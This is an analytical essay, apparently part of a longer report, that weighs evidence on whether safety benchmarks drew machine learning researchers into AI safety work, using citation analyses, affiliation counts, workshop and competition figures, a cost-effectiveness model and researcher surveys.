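Citations to a benchmark would be more useful evidence if someone sorted them by how the citing paper uses the benchmark, as researchers have done in other fields. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) examined citations to dataset papers from a software engineering conference. It separated strong citations, where the citing paper used the data, from weak ones, which usually mention the dataset as an example. Many of the strong citations came from the teams that had made the datasets.

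Large reviews can also inflate citation totals. *LAND* (2026) studied datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates features of the brain, and found that most dataset citations in a given year came from large review papers, while the median citing paper cited one dataset. A survey that lists 50 benchmarks adds a citation to each, though its authors may not have run any of them.

For safety benchmarks, a useful scheme would distinguish three purposes.

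| Purpose | What the citing paper does | What that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Reports a score on the benchmark | Its authors used the benchmark, perhaps alongside many others |
| Background | Mentions the benchmark in a survey or introduction | Its authors knew of it |
| Safety motive | Gives the benchmark's safety concern as a reason for the work | The concern reached its authors, though they may be repeating a convention |

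A paper can have more than one purpose. Those most likely to be evidence that a benchmark drew new researchers into safety work introduce a new method, test it on the benchmark and state a safety motive, though their authors' earlier work would still need checking.

The closest thing to an application of this scheme concerns TruthfulQA. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) covers the 50 language models ranked highest in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. The team read the report, blog post or model card that accompanied each of the 29 releases these models came from.

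Eight of the 29 release publications gave a TruthfulQA result, more than for any other open safety dataset. All eight belong under "test". Röttger and colleagues remark, without giving an exact number, that developers often presented the result as a measure of capability instead of safety, so at least some of the eight do not belong under "safety motive". TruthfulQA had become a routine part of launching a general-purpose model. Its makers may have wanted this kind of success, but it is different from persuading researchers to work on truthfulness.

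All 29 releases came from industry laboratories, so they aren't evidence about academics. To study academics, someone could take a random sample of 100 papers that cite TruthfulQA and sort them by hand according to why they cite it. If 20 of them proposed ways to make models more truthful, the share among all citing papers would probably be between 12% and 28%, which would be precise enough to show that most citations had some other purpose.

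Most safety datasets are used much less than TruthfulQA. Röttger and colleagues catalogued 144 open ones. The 29 releases they studied used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once, though some of the 144 came out after those releases.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 31 benchmark papers and 382 other papers on the same subjects (jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination) were cited. All the papers came from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Excluding self-citations, the benchmark papers had an average of 30.6 citations and the others 47.8.

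A few very popular papers pull up the second average, so Chu and colleagues also compared ranks. Their results imply that a randomly chosen benchmark paper has more citations than a randomly chosen other paper about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. That difference could be due to chance. The benchmark paper has more stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, about 67% of the time, and this difference was statistically significant. Benchmarks therefore seem to appeal somewhat more to people looking for code, but they have no clear advantage in citations.

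New attacks and defenses did about as well as benchmarks, which is modest evidence against the idea that benchmarks are especially good at attracting researchers. But two years may be too short for a benchmark to become established, and the comparison covers only papers that appeared on well-known reading lists. Chu and colleagues also note that no central record shows which benchmarks people use, so citations and stars are only indirect measures of use.

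Their results give some support to Hendrycks and Woodside's warning about clumsy software. Benchmark papers with code that ran gained citations faster than those with no accessible code. But only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and neat, well-maintained code had no measurable effect on citations. Citations were more strongly related to the authors' prominence. Among the 31 benchmark papers, the correlation between citations and the highest h-index of any author (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work) was 0.73. Some researchers may have chosen a benchmark because someone famous made it, though famous researchers may also have built better benchmarks.

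## Who writes the papers

In 2026, only about one in six safety papers in the conference count had a visible tie to a safety organization or funder. The compilers concluded that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the safety ecosystem. Their data support that conclusion, but someone outside the ecosystem may already have been working on the same problem for a decade.

### Links to safety organizations and funders

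The compilers listed safety organizations, training programs and funders, then searched for those names on the first page and in the acknowledgments of each safety paper. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention, and only the first two counted as links.

The model also chose a primary organization for each paper, the one that seemed to have led the work. A company qualified only if its authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind coauthor among university researchers linked the paper to DeepMind but did not make DeepMind the primary organization. Fellowship programs could qualify even if the authors only thanked them.

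| Years | Papers with a link | Papers with full text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 (derived) | About 445 | About 1,340 | About 33% |
| 2026 | 150 | 954 | 16% |
| All years | About 600 | About 2,300 | About 26% |

MATS, a fellowship program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. The compilers say they were too generous in assigning papers to Mila. When every affiliation is counted, companies come first, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

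The 2019 share comes from only nine papers. If they were a random sample from a larger literature, the true share could be from about 21% to 86%. The years 2020 to 2025 are a better baseline, and by that measure the ecosystem's share has halved.

The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, for example when authors thanked a mentor deep in an appendix. A hand-picked list may also omit new or little-known groups.

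Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the 2021 safety agenda, pointed out in comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* that selecting papers by organization can miss even work by people with strong safety interests. The database included AugMix, a 2019 method by Hendrycks and others for making image classifiers more robust, but not Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark from the same year, which had four times as many citations. The main difference, Steinhardt wrote, was AugMix's coauthors at DeepMind. The conference count includes a wider range of papers, but it would still count a doctoral student with no listed affiliation or funder as an outsider.

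### Whether the growth came from outside

Papers without a link rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, which accounts for 85% of the increase, or about 83% after allowing for the missed affiliations. Linked papers would account for half the growth only if the compilers had overlooked links on about 330 of the 804 papers. Their conclusion therefore holds as a statement about affiliations and funding.

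These links are much weaker evidence about recruitment. Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many people who do no safety research, so a paper can have a link even if its authors are new to the subject. A vision researcher who takes up robustness with an Open Philanthropy grant is also a newcomer, though the money may have mattered more than any benchmark. Papers without a link could come from several kinds of author.

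| Author of a paper without a link | Earlier papers | Bearing on the benchmark claim |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing robustness researcher | The same problem | No entry |
| Open-set researcher who adopts the newer name | The same problem under an older term | Relabeling by the author |
| New doctoral student | Few or none | Support only if the benchmark influenced the choice of topic |
| Vision researcher who switched | Other topics | Support if the benchmark came first and drew the researcher in |
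| Former safety fellow now at a university | Safety research | Recruitment by the ecosystem |

The affiliation check can't distinguish these people because it treats each paper separately. It also covers little of the work for which the benchmark claim is most plausible. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by training methods for alignment with 457. Adversarial robustness has 298, and the safety class mostly leaves out work on truthfulness and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Outsiders may be even more common in those areas, but the compilers did not check affiliations outside the safety class.

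Some authors may look new only because they changed conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The average share of their papers at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Someone who had long worked on harmful chatbot answers could therefore enter the conference count by sending a paper to ICLR instead of a language conference.

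This probably explains only a small part of the growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) included language conferences in a separate count and still found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

### Countries and institutions

ETO's figures also suggest growth outside the ecosystem, because much of it took place far from the best-known safety organizations. Safety research grew fastest in India and China, while the organizations with the most papers in the conference count are in North America and Britain.

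ETO gives each country's total number of safety articles for 2019–2024 and the growth in its annual output. If output grew at a steady rate, these two figures can be used to estimate roughly how many more articles each country produced in 2024 than in 2019.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in annual output | Estimated rise in articles per year | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
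| China | 6,772 | 365% | 1,670 | 35.5 |
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,000 | 48.1 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 960 | 13.0 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 370 | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 320 | 37.8 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 210 | 39.8 |

China and India together account for about half of the estimated rise across the ten largest producers. The United States is still the largest producer, but it contributed only about a fifth of the rise. These shares are approximate, partly because an article with authors in two countries counts for both.

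Among Chinese articles, 13.5% are in the most cited group, compared with 13.9% of American articles and only 4.3% of Indian ones. ETO's previous edition defined this group as the top tenth of each year's articles. If ETO still uses that definition, the newness of Indian articles does not fully explain their low figure. Some of India's growth may be in applied work that few machine learning researchers read.

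The geographic pattern is compatible with the claim that safety benchmarks drew mainstream researchers, since researchers in Beijing can download a free dataset as easily as those in Berkeley. But growth in explainability and bias research, or in AI research generally, could have produced the same pattern without any safety benchmark.

Safety articles are also spread across very many institutions. Carnegie Mellon has the most with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The ten largest producers together account for at most 8% of about 56,000 articles. Among companies, Google, Microsoft and IBM lead. Bosch, a German engineering firm, has 93, and Baidu, in tenth place, has 76.

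Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in ETO's top ten companies, so each had no more than 76 articles in six years. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* used a narrower definition and found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024. Some company research is never published as a paper, but most of the published literature that meets ETO's broad definition comes from elsewhere.

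Leading universities also produce more safety papers than leading companies do, but safety makes up a smaller share of their generative AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined generative AI papers from a selection of universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for joint papers among their institutions. The universities produced the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies 255. This was 14% of the universities' generative AI papers and 20% of the companies'.

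### Tracing authors' earlier work

Finding out how many safety authors are new to their topics would require checking their earlier publications. No published study appears to have done this for AI safety, though the records exist.

Such a study would first define each topic broadly enough to include older names, so that open-set recognition counts as work on unfamiliar inputs. It would then find each author's first paper on the topic and classify everything the author had published in, say, the previous five years. An author could count as a new entrant to safety research only if those earlier papers were all on other topics, or if there were none. The study would also need to check for earlier safety fellowships, grants and coauthors.

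Each person who switched would then need to be matched with researchers who did not switch but had the same subfield, career length, output, citations and type of institution in the year before the switch. What those researchers did next is the best available estimate of what the switchers would have done otherwise.

Suppose a study matched 1,000 researchers who moved into out-of-distribution detection with 1,000 similar researchers who did not. Of the matches, 600 stayed in ordinary image recognition, 250 took up closely related work on model uncertainty, and 150 moved to another safety problem. Safety research would then have gained about 600 researchers, and the other 400 switchers would probably have done related work anyway. To connect that gain to a benchmark, the study would have to show that switchers used the benchmark in their first papers on the topic.

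The study should also record what else those first papers build on, because a promising method can draw researchers just as a dataset can. In the same exchange about the TAI database, Steinhardt discussed verification, which aims to prove mathematically that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer. Steinhardt credited its popularity among academics to two early papers, one of them co-written by Steinhardt, that offered promising methods.

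Matching would not settle every dispute about what would have happened otherwise. The database's compiler doubted that Hendrycks's papers belonged in it, thinking they would have appeared even if nobody had been working on the safety of transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed but accepted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years. Publication records also don't show private concerns, so if someone who was already worried about AI is matched with someone who wasn't, the benchmark may get credit for a move that the worry caused.

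In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues studied 16,979 papers about large language models and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were entering from areas of computer science other than language processing. A similar figure for safety benchmarks would come much closer than a count of papers to testing whether the benchmarks drew mainstream machine learning researchers.

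Jurgens's study of language researchers shows why the categories must be narrow. When Jurgens sorted papers into 50 fine groups, researchers who moved away from language conferences had changed topics noticeably more than those who stayed. A standard classification had hidden this difference because it labeled about 74% of the papers "Artificial Intelligence". A safety study with broad labels would miss a switch from ordinary image classification to detecting unfamiliar images.

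Students are harder to classify because they have little or no earlier work. An adviser's publications would help show whether a student had joined an existing safety group, but they are often hard to link to the student. Jurgens found an adviser's record for only 374 of 1,228 doctoral students.

The largest published dataset on safety authors only hints at how many are new. Of the 9,634 authors whom Roytburg and Miller classified as working purely on safety, 87% had only one paper in the collection. Some must be newcomers, but others may be coauthors who contributed only once. The share was almost the same in ethics (86%), so it doesn't suggest that safety is unusually good at attracting new people.

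*What holds AI safety together?* looked at careers in a much smaller collection of 200 well-known papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect others. Most had changed institutions in mid-career, often between a university and a company. These moves don't show that they changed topic, though, and many may have worked on safety throughout. Affiliations can also mislead, because fellows sometimes list the university where they are studying instead of the safety program that hosted the work.

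### How readily scientists change topic

Without those author histories, we can look to research on other sciences, which suggests that scientists will take up a new topic if it is close to their own, but that getting them to move much further is expensive.

The best evidence on what it costs to draw researchers to a new topic comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls from the US National Institutes of Health for research on particular topics, each with its own funding. Myers measured how similar the text of each call was to scientists' earlier publications, giving more weight to rare shared terms, and then used a statistical model to estimate how similarity, funding and expected competition affected the decision to apply.

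Moving a scientist one standard deviation away from earlier work took about four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the 2018 working paper by Myers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That distance is small. In one of Myers's examples, for a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the gap between testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals and testing one for the monkey relative of HIV.

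The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Switching topics probably costs less in machine learning. A single piece of medical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an image classification researcher can test a detector with the computers and many of the pictures they already use. Officials at the health institutes also use the calls to fill gaps that scientists have neglected, so Myers may have measured what it costs to move scientists to unattractive topics.

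The 2025 *Nature* paper on the "pivot penalty" also found that new research has less impact the further its authors move from their past focus. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the study, praised its data but raised other possible explanations, such as changing preferences at journals and the timing of rewards. It also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. By a journal-based measure, a researcher could move from image classification to adversarial robustness, keep citing papers from the same few conferences, and hardly register as having pivoted. The penalty might be correspondingly small.

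*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying for doctoral study in a new discipline were less likely to get in. A recommendation from someone who published in that discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These disadvantages could discourage a physicist or philosopher from moving into machine learning, but a computer science student who chooses robustness as a first project isn't changing discipline.

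Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, identified 918,862 changes of main subfield among computer scientists between 1990 and 2025, 54% of them into AI. Most of those who moved were mid-career and moderately well established, while early-career researchers tended to stay in the field where they had trained. But the study used only three subfields (AI, systems and theory), so it did not count moves between AI topics. Someone who regularly published in two subfields could also appear to switch back and forth.

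This research suggests that most people who switched to the benchmarked problems probably came from nearby topics. A vision researcher could take up ImageNet-C or a detection test with few new skills and little new equipment, which is what Hendrycks and Woodside wanted benchmarks to make possible. But the switch was easiest for researchers already studying blurred images, open-set recognition or model uncertainty, and many of them only needed to change the name of their work. New doctoral students could enter just as easily, so they probably make up much of the rest.

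## Workshops, competitions and researchers' own accounts

Safety organizers have also tried to reach machine learning researchers directly, through conference workshops, social events and prize competitions. The larger events attracted several hundred people. But the Center for AI Safety's estimates for three of them assumed very small shifts in what participants worked on, based on practitioners' beliefs. Surveys and interviews provide some evidence of which arguments researchers like, but much less evidence of why they chose their topics.

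### Attendance and entries

Around 100 people attended Safe ML, a workshop at the 2019 ICLR conference, and the organizers accepted 35 papers, according to Krakovna (2019) in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*. Fourteen papers were about adversarial examples and only five about long-term safety. The other 16 covered interpretability, fairness, privacy and several other subjects.

Krakovna, who co-organized the workshop, wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples. That field already had more than 1,000 papers, so its researchers probably submitted work they were doing anyway. The organizers sorted all the papers into a safety scheme that put fairness under "specification" and privacy under "assurance". Counting all 35 papers as new interest in safety would therefore include many that belonged to existing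 lines of research.

By then, long-term problems also had tasks that could be scored. In one of the five long-term papers, Ryan Carey altered classic test environments so that the reward an agent observed differed from the true one. In another, Kenton and colleagues measured how well agents avoided catastrophes in small simulated worlds. But neither task was an established benchmark, so the small number of long-term papers is weak evidence about whether a benchmark would have attracted more.

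The Center for AI Safety ran or helped to run most of the later events with published figures. Its year-end newsletters, *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024), cover those two years. For 2022, its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) lists a budget and an approximate cost per participant for each event. Dividing the budget by the cost per participant gives a rough attendance.

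| Event | Papers or entries | People |
|---|---|---|
| Safe ML workshop, ICLR 2019 | 35 accepted | About 100 |
| ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | – | About 550 (derived) |
| ML Safety social, NeurIPS 2022 | – | About 350 (derived) |
| Trojan Detection Competition, NeurIPS 2023 | Over 3,400 entries | Over 125 teams |
| Safety socials, ICML and NeurIPS 2023 | – | Roughly 300 at each |
| Workshop on the safety of AI agents, NeurIPS 2024 | 51 submitted, 34 accepted | – |
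| Safety socials, ICML and ICLR 2024 | – | An estimated 200 or more |
| SafeBench competition, 2024 | – | 120 registered |

The 2022 figures are very rough estimates, and the center used a generous definition of participation. It counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes or followed at least one complete presentation at the workshop, so the figures could include people with little interest in the subject.

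The socials probably attracted many people who already knew the field. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited people "interested in or working on AI safety topics" and suggested that they might meet authors whose papers they had read. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers in the conference count more than tripled, while the socials seem to have become smaller. The drop may not mean much, because one of the two conferences was ICLR in 2024 instead of NeurIPS, but the mismatch still makes attendance a poor measure of recruitment.

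The 3,400 competition entries average about 27 per team, because teams submit again each time they improve their method. The number of teams is a better measure of interest, though it doesn't show how many had worked on the problem before. SafeBench is less relevant to the benchmark claim, which is about researchers who use benchmarks. It offered $250,000 to people who designed new safety benchmarks, so the 120 people who registered were prospective benchmark makers.

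A workshop paper takes less commitment than a conference paper. The 2024 NeurIPS workshop accepted two-thirds of its submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conferences. Researchers can therefore try out a topic at a workshop and then drop it.

### Prizes for discussing existential risk

Organizers advertised the 2022 workshop to machine learning researchers through the ML Safety Newsletter, which *MLSN #3* describes as designed to be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". A later issue announced $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. The organizers believed the workshop was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

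The second $50,000 went against the strategy of recruiting researchers with a benchmark score and not mentioning extinction. It also makes the workshop hard to use as evidence that researchers entered the field, because an author could relabel a finished robustness paper by adding an appendix about existential risk, then compete for a cash award. But the rules required entrants to engage with existing arguments about the risk, so at least some must have read them, and a few may have changed direction afterwards.

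The Center for AI Safety, which organized the workshop, assumed in its cost-effectiveness model that entrants' submissions would not be significantly more relevant to safety than the work they would have done otherwise. It thought a small shift in their later research was plausible. The concession is useful because the organizers had good reason to believe in the workshop.

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), an issue of a weekly safety newsletter, summarized about 15 of the workshop's papers. One examined adversarial attacks on language models that detect malware, which is close to the problem Biggio and colleagues had studied a decade earlier with simpler detectors. Two others drew finer distinctions between kinds of unfamiliar input. Some were closer to the safety ecosystem's concerns, including one that found debate didn't help people answer questions correctly.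 The summarized papers were chosen for interest, so they don't show what share of the workshop each type made up, but they included both old robustness topics and newer alignment topics.

Another set of prizes rewarded a change in the research itself. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists three best-paper awards at ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference, for robustness to threats beyond small changes to an image, including attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender doesn't know about in advance. A robustness researcher could not win by adding an appendix to a paper about the standard task. But most of the likely winners already worked on adversarial examples, so the awards were better suited to redirecting that field than to bringing new researchers into it.

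Free computing was another attraction. In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety opened a computing cluster to safety researchers, and it says the cluster had supported around 350 of them and 109 papers by the end of 2024. In a 2023 survey of users, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work.

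Those answers are closer to a counterfactual than attendance figures are, because the users described what would have happened without the cluster. But they described the scope of a project, and a laboratory might have studied the same topic on a smaller scale. People who receive free computing also have a reason to praise it. The cluster is mainly an alternative to benchmarks as an explanation for researchers' interest in safety, since someone who took up a safety problem in 2023 may have come for the dataset, the prize money or the free computing.

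### A number for redirected research

The center's 2023 model is a rare attempt to quantify how much research an event redirects. It covers the workshop, the social and the Trojan Detection Challenge, all from 2022. Competitors in the challenge had to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a machine learning model that appear only under particular conditions.

The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The center gave other topics higher or lower relevance. It also weighted people by role, so that a professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. The value of a participant's career is

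$$Q=s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt,$$

where $s$ is the weight for the person's role, $a$ is ability, $h$ is the amount of research done at time $t$ (in years), $r$ is its relevance, $p$ is productivity, $d$ is a discount for research done later, and $k$ is the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of an event is the difference between this value with the event and without it, added up over all participants.

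The center illustrates the method with an invented program that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 scientists. Each has a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness and staying for 60 years. Without discounting, the program yields an expected 0.6 research years per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars. Even a 1% chance of moving someone looks valuable if the effect lasts a whole career.

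For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the center assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already worked on relevant trojans research. It rated that topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The other half worked on topics it rated a tenth as relevant. The average relevance before the competition was therefore

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times 0.1=5.05.$$

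The center then assumed that 2% of these people's research would shift to trojans afterwards:

$$0.98\times 5.05+0.02\times 10\approx 5.15.$$

The calculation gives 5.15 only if the 2% comes evenly from everything participants were doing, including trojans research. In that case, half of the 2% was already going to trojans research, so the topic's share rises from 50% to 51%. If the whole 2% had come from other topics, the average would have risen to about 5.25.

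At roughly $300 per participant, the $65,000 competition would have had a little over 200 entrants. One percentage point of their research would equal the work of about two people. The model's figure is lower because many entrants were engineers, and the center assumed that engineers would not change what they worked on. The organizers therefore assumed that a competition with a clear task and a leaderboard would redirect the work of the equivalent of one or two researchers.

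| Program | Cost | Approximate cost per participant | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | $200 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | $15 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Of the three events, the competition is the most like a benchmark and has the lowest estimated return. That ranking is only weak evidence against benchmarks, because most of the gap comes from how the center weighted participants. When it counted all participants equally, the workshop produced 1.7 times as many research years per dollar as the competition. When it weighted professors at ten and engineers at a tenth, the ratio rose to more than nine. Those weights may be sensible for judging influence on a field,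 but they have little to do with whether a scored task attracts newcomers.

The choice of topic matters as much. The center also modeled an imaginary prize for work on making AI systems averse to seeking power, and rated this work 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With a smaller budget than the trojan competition and the same 2% shift, the prize came out about 25 times as cost-effective. The center acknowledged that the result could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views about relevance.

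### The dispute over the inputs

Readers of the model soon asked where the assumed shifts had come from. One reader ran the code for the social and found that the average relevance of an attendee's research rose from 0.206 to 0.2574, or about 25%. This seemed surprisingly large to the reader for a social event, so they asked whether the center knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun there.

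Nearly all of the rise comes from one term in the code, one-fifth multiplied by 100. The reader took this to mean that 100 people each shifted slightly. It could equally mean that a single person had a one-in-five chance of moving to a topic rated at 100. Both interpretations give the same result, but they are very different accounts of recruitment.

Another reader wrote that the results depended heavily on estimates of how many people the events "converted", which the post did not explain. The model's authors replied that they had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programs what participants worked on before and after. They conceded this was "far from a perfect process" and said they would want to survey participants at both points in future. The Center for AI Safety had already warned in a footnote that this was "not a robust method" for such an important number, and had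 recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

The authors defended the ranking of the three events. They estimated that the events' effects on relevance differed by a factor of only about two, compared with about 20 for cost per participant and seven for the seniority of attendees. The reader was not persuaded, because a workshop might produce 100 times as many conversions as a social. That objection seems right, since the factor of two came from the same practitioners as the other numbers.

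A before-and-after survey would be a great improvement, but it could not detect a shift as small as the one the center assumed. Suppose researchers compare participants with a control group after the event, recording only whether each person works on trojans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 51% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. Following the same people over time would reduce that number, though not to the 200 or so who entered. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take only about 400 people in each group. Organizers could therefore detect large-scale recruitment fairly easily, but they would have great difficulty proving that competitions recruit a few people.

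### Which safety texts researchers liked

Hendrycks expected technical problems to succeed with machine learning researchers where philosophical arguments would fail. The most direct test of that idea is a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Collin Burns. They showed introductory texts on AI safety to randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Most texts had 28 readers, and a few had 29 or 30.

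The readers rated, among other things, how much they liked each text and how much they agreed with it. Gates reported that they preferred texts written for a machine learning audience, and that these texts tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine learning researchers. One commenter on Gates and Burns was mildly surprised that Steinhardt's *More Is Different* had done so well and that Ajeya Cotra's writing on AI risk had done badly. Steinhardt had co-written the 2021 safety agenda for a machine learning audience.

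The result supports Hendrycks on tone, but only large differences between texts are trustworthy because there were just 28 readers. If half of them liked a text, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. Gates and Burns also chose mostly short texts aimed at machine learning researchers, which left fewer philosophical ones to compare. The study did not involve a benchmark, and researchers may enjoy a technical essay on safety without changing what they work on.

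A text that appeals to machine learning researchers may also leave out what safety researchers most want to tell them. One commenter hoped someone would find or write material that both persuaded machine learning researchers and directly communicated the most pressing concerns about alignment. Benchmarks have the same problem, as the standard adversarial example task showed.

### Interviews and opinion surveys

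Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The interviews covered the risks of advanced AI, the alignment problem and interest in working on alignment. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

That is a large effect for one conversation, but an interview about AI risk is a far more direct form of persuasion than a dataset of blurry photographs. The people who agreed to talk were also not typical. Gates said that the response rate was generally very low and that the sample leaned toward friendly people, although the invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced the bias toward people already concerned about it. Researchers can also change their beliefs without changing what they work on.

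Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, then looked for ways to predict which researchers would be receptive, for example from demographic information. Gates called the process messy and gave up on publishing the work behind the conclusions, so others cannot check them. They may still be useful as advice from someone who has talked to many researchers.

Larger surveys show that approval of safety research is common. In an earlier survey of 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, a strong majority thought the field should give safety research higher priority. Yet in the conference count, safety research made up no more than 1% of accepted papers in any year before 2023. The count's narrow definition explains some of the gap, but people can also want more safety research and expect others to do it.

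In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 738 machine learning experts in a rerun of its 2016 survey (Stewart and Grace, 2022). With that many respondents, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is under four percentage points, and repeating questions can show whether opinion in the field has changed. However, the survey was about progress in AI, and a change in average opinion would not show that a benchmark had caused it or that anyone had switched research topics.

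Surveys of this kind have generally not measured how familiar respondents were with AI safety. The percentage who approve of "safety research" may include both a medical imaging specialist thinking of reliable diagnoses and someone at an AI company thinking of deceptive models.

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has surveyed people who now work on safety about what brought them there. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of its staff wrote that the surveys, along with many individual conversations, suggest that past programs to bring in talent had large and predictable effects. The funder pays for such programs, so it has a stake in the answer. Its surveys are also more likely to reach people who joined the safety ecosystem than vision researchers who improve detection scores without calling the work safety. To learn what drew those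 researchers in, someone would have to find the papers that report the scores and ask their authors what else they had considered working on.

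## Whether problems with benchmarks grew faster than problems without them

If benchmarks draw researchers, safety problems with early benchmarks should have grown faster than similar problems without them. The available counts only partly fit this prediction. Honesty and deception in AI systems had no established benchmark in 2022, and deception still accounts for few papers at the main conferences. But interpretability, which had few agreed measures of success, overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. The biggest jump in safety papers came in 2024, when several other causes also contributed.

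### The 2022 ratings and the conference count

In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside in 2022 rated each safety problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three dots for neglectedness meant that hardly anyone was working on the problem. A few of the 17 safety topics in the conference count, compiled four years later, roughly match the problems they rated.

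| Problem rated in 2022 | Neglectedness | Researchers at the time | Nearest topic in the conference count | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | A large, well-funded community | Interpretability | 657 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 | Numerous | Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Calibration (matching confidence to accuracy) | 1 | Perhaps three times as many as anomaly detection | None | – |
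| Anomaly detection | 2 | Many | Monitoring | 53 |
| Trojans | 2 | A five-year-old field | None | – |
| Honesty | 3 | A new area | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Power-aversion | 3 | A handful | None | – |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | A handful | None | – |

Adversarial robustness had a standard score and a public leaderboard by 2022, and it has almost nine times as many papers as deception, which fits the claim that benchmarks draw researchers. But adversarial robustness also had far more researchers to begin with, and a large community keeps producing papers whether or not anyone new joins.

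A deception benchmark would also have had little to measure in 2019, because until recently few models were capable enough to pursue a hidden aim. Some honesty research may also be classified under other topics. Hendrycks and Woodside described early work that looked for clusters of true and false statements inside a model, which could easily be counted as interpretability. Although the field had no established metric, they expected honesty to become less neglected soon because the idea was "a very easy sell to the ML community".

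Their comments on anomaly detection also weaken the case that metrics attract researchers. They attributed the field's many researchers to "many years of community building". The most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Both fields had a simple score and could use familiar image collections, so having a benchmark can't explain the tenfold difference in citations.

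### Interpretability without agreed metrics

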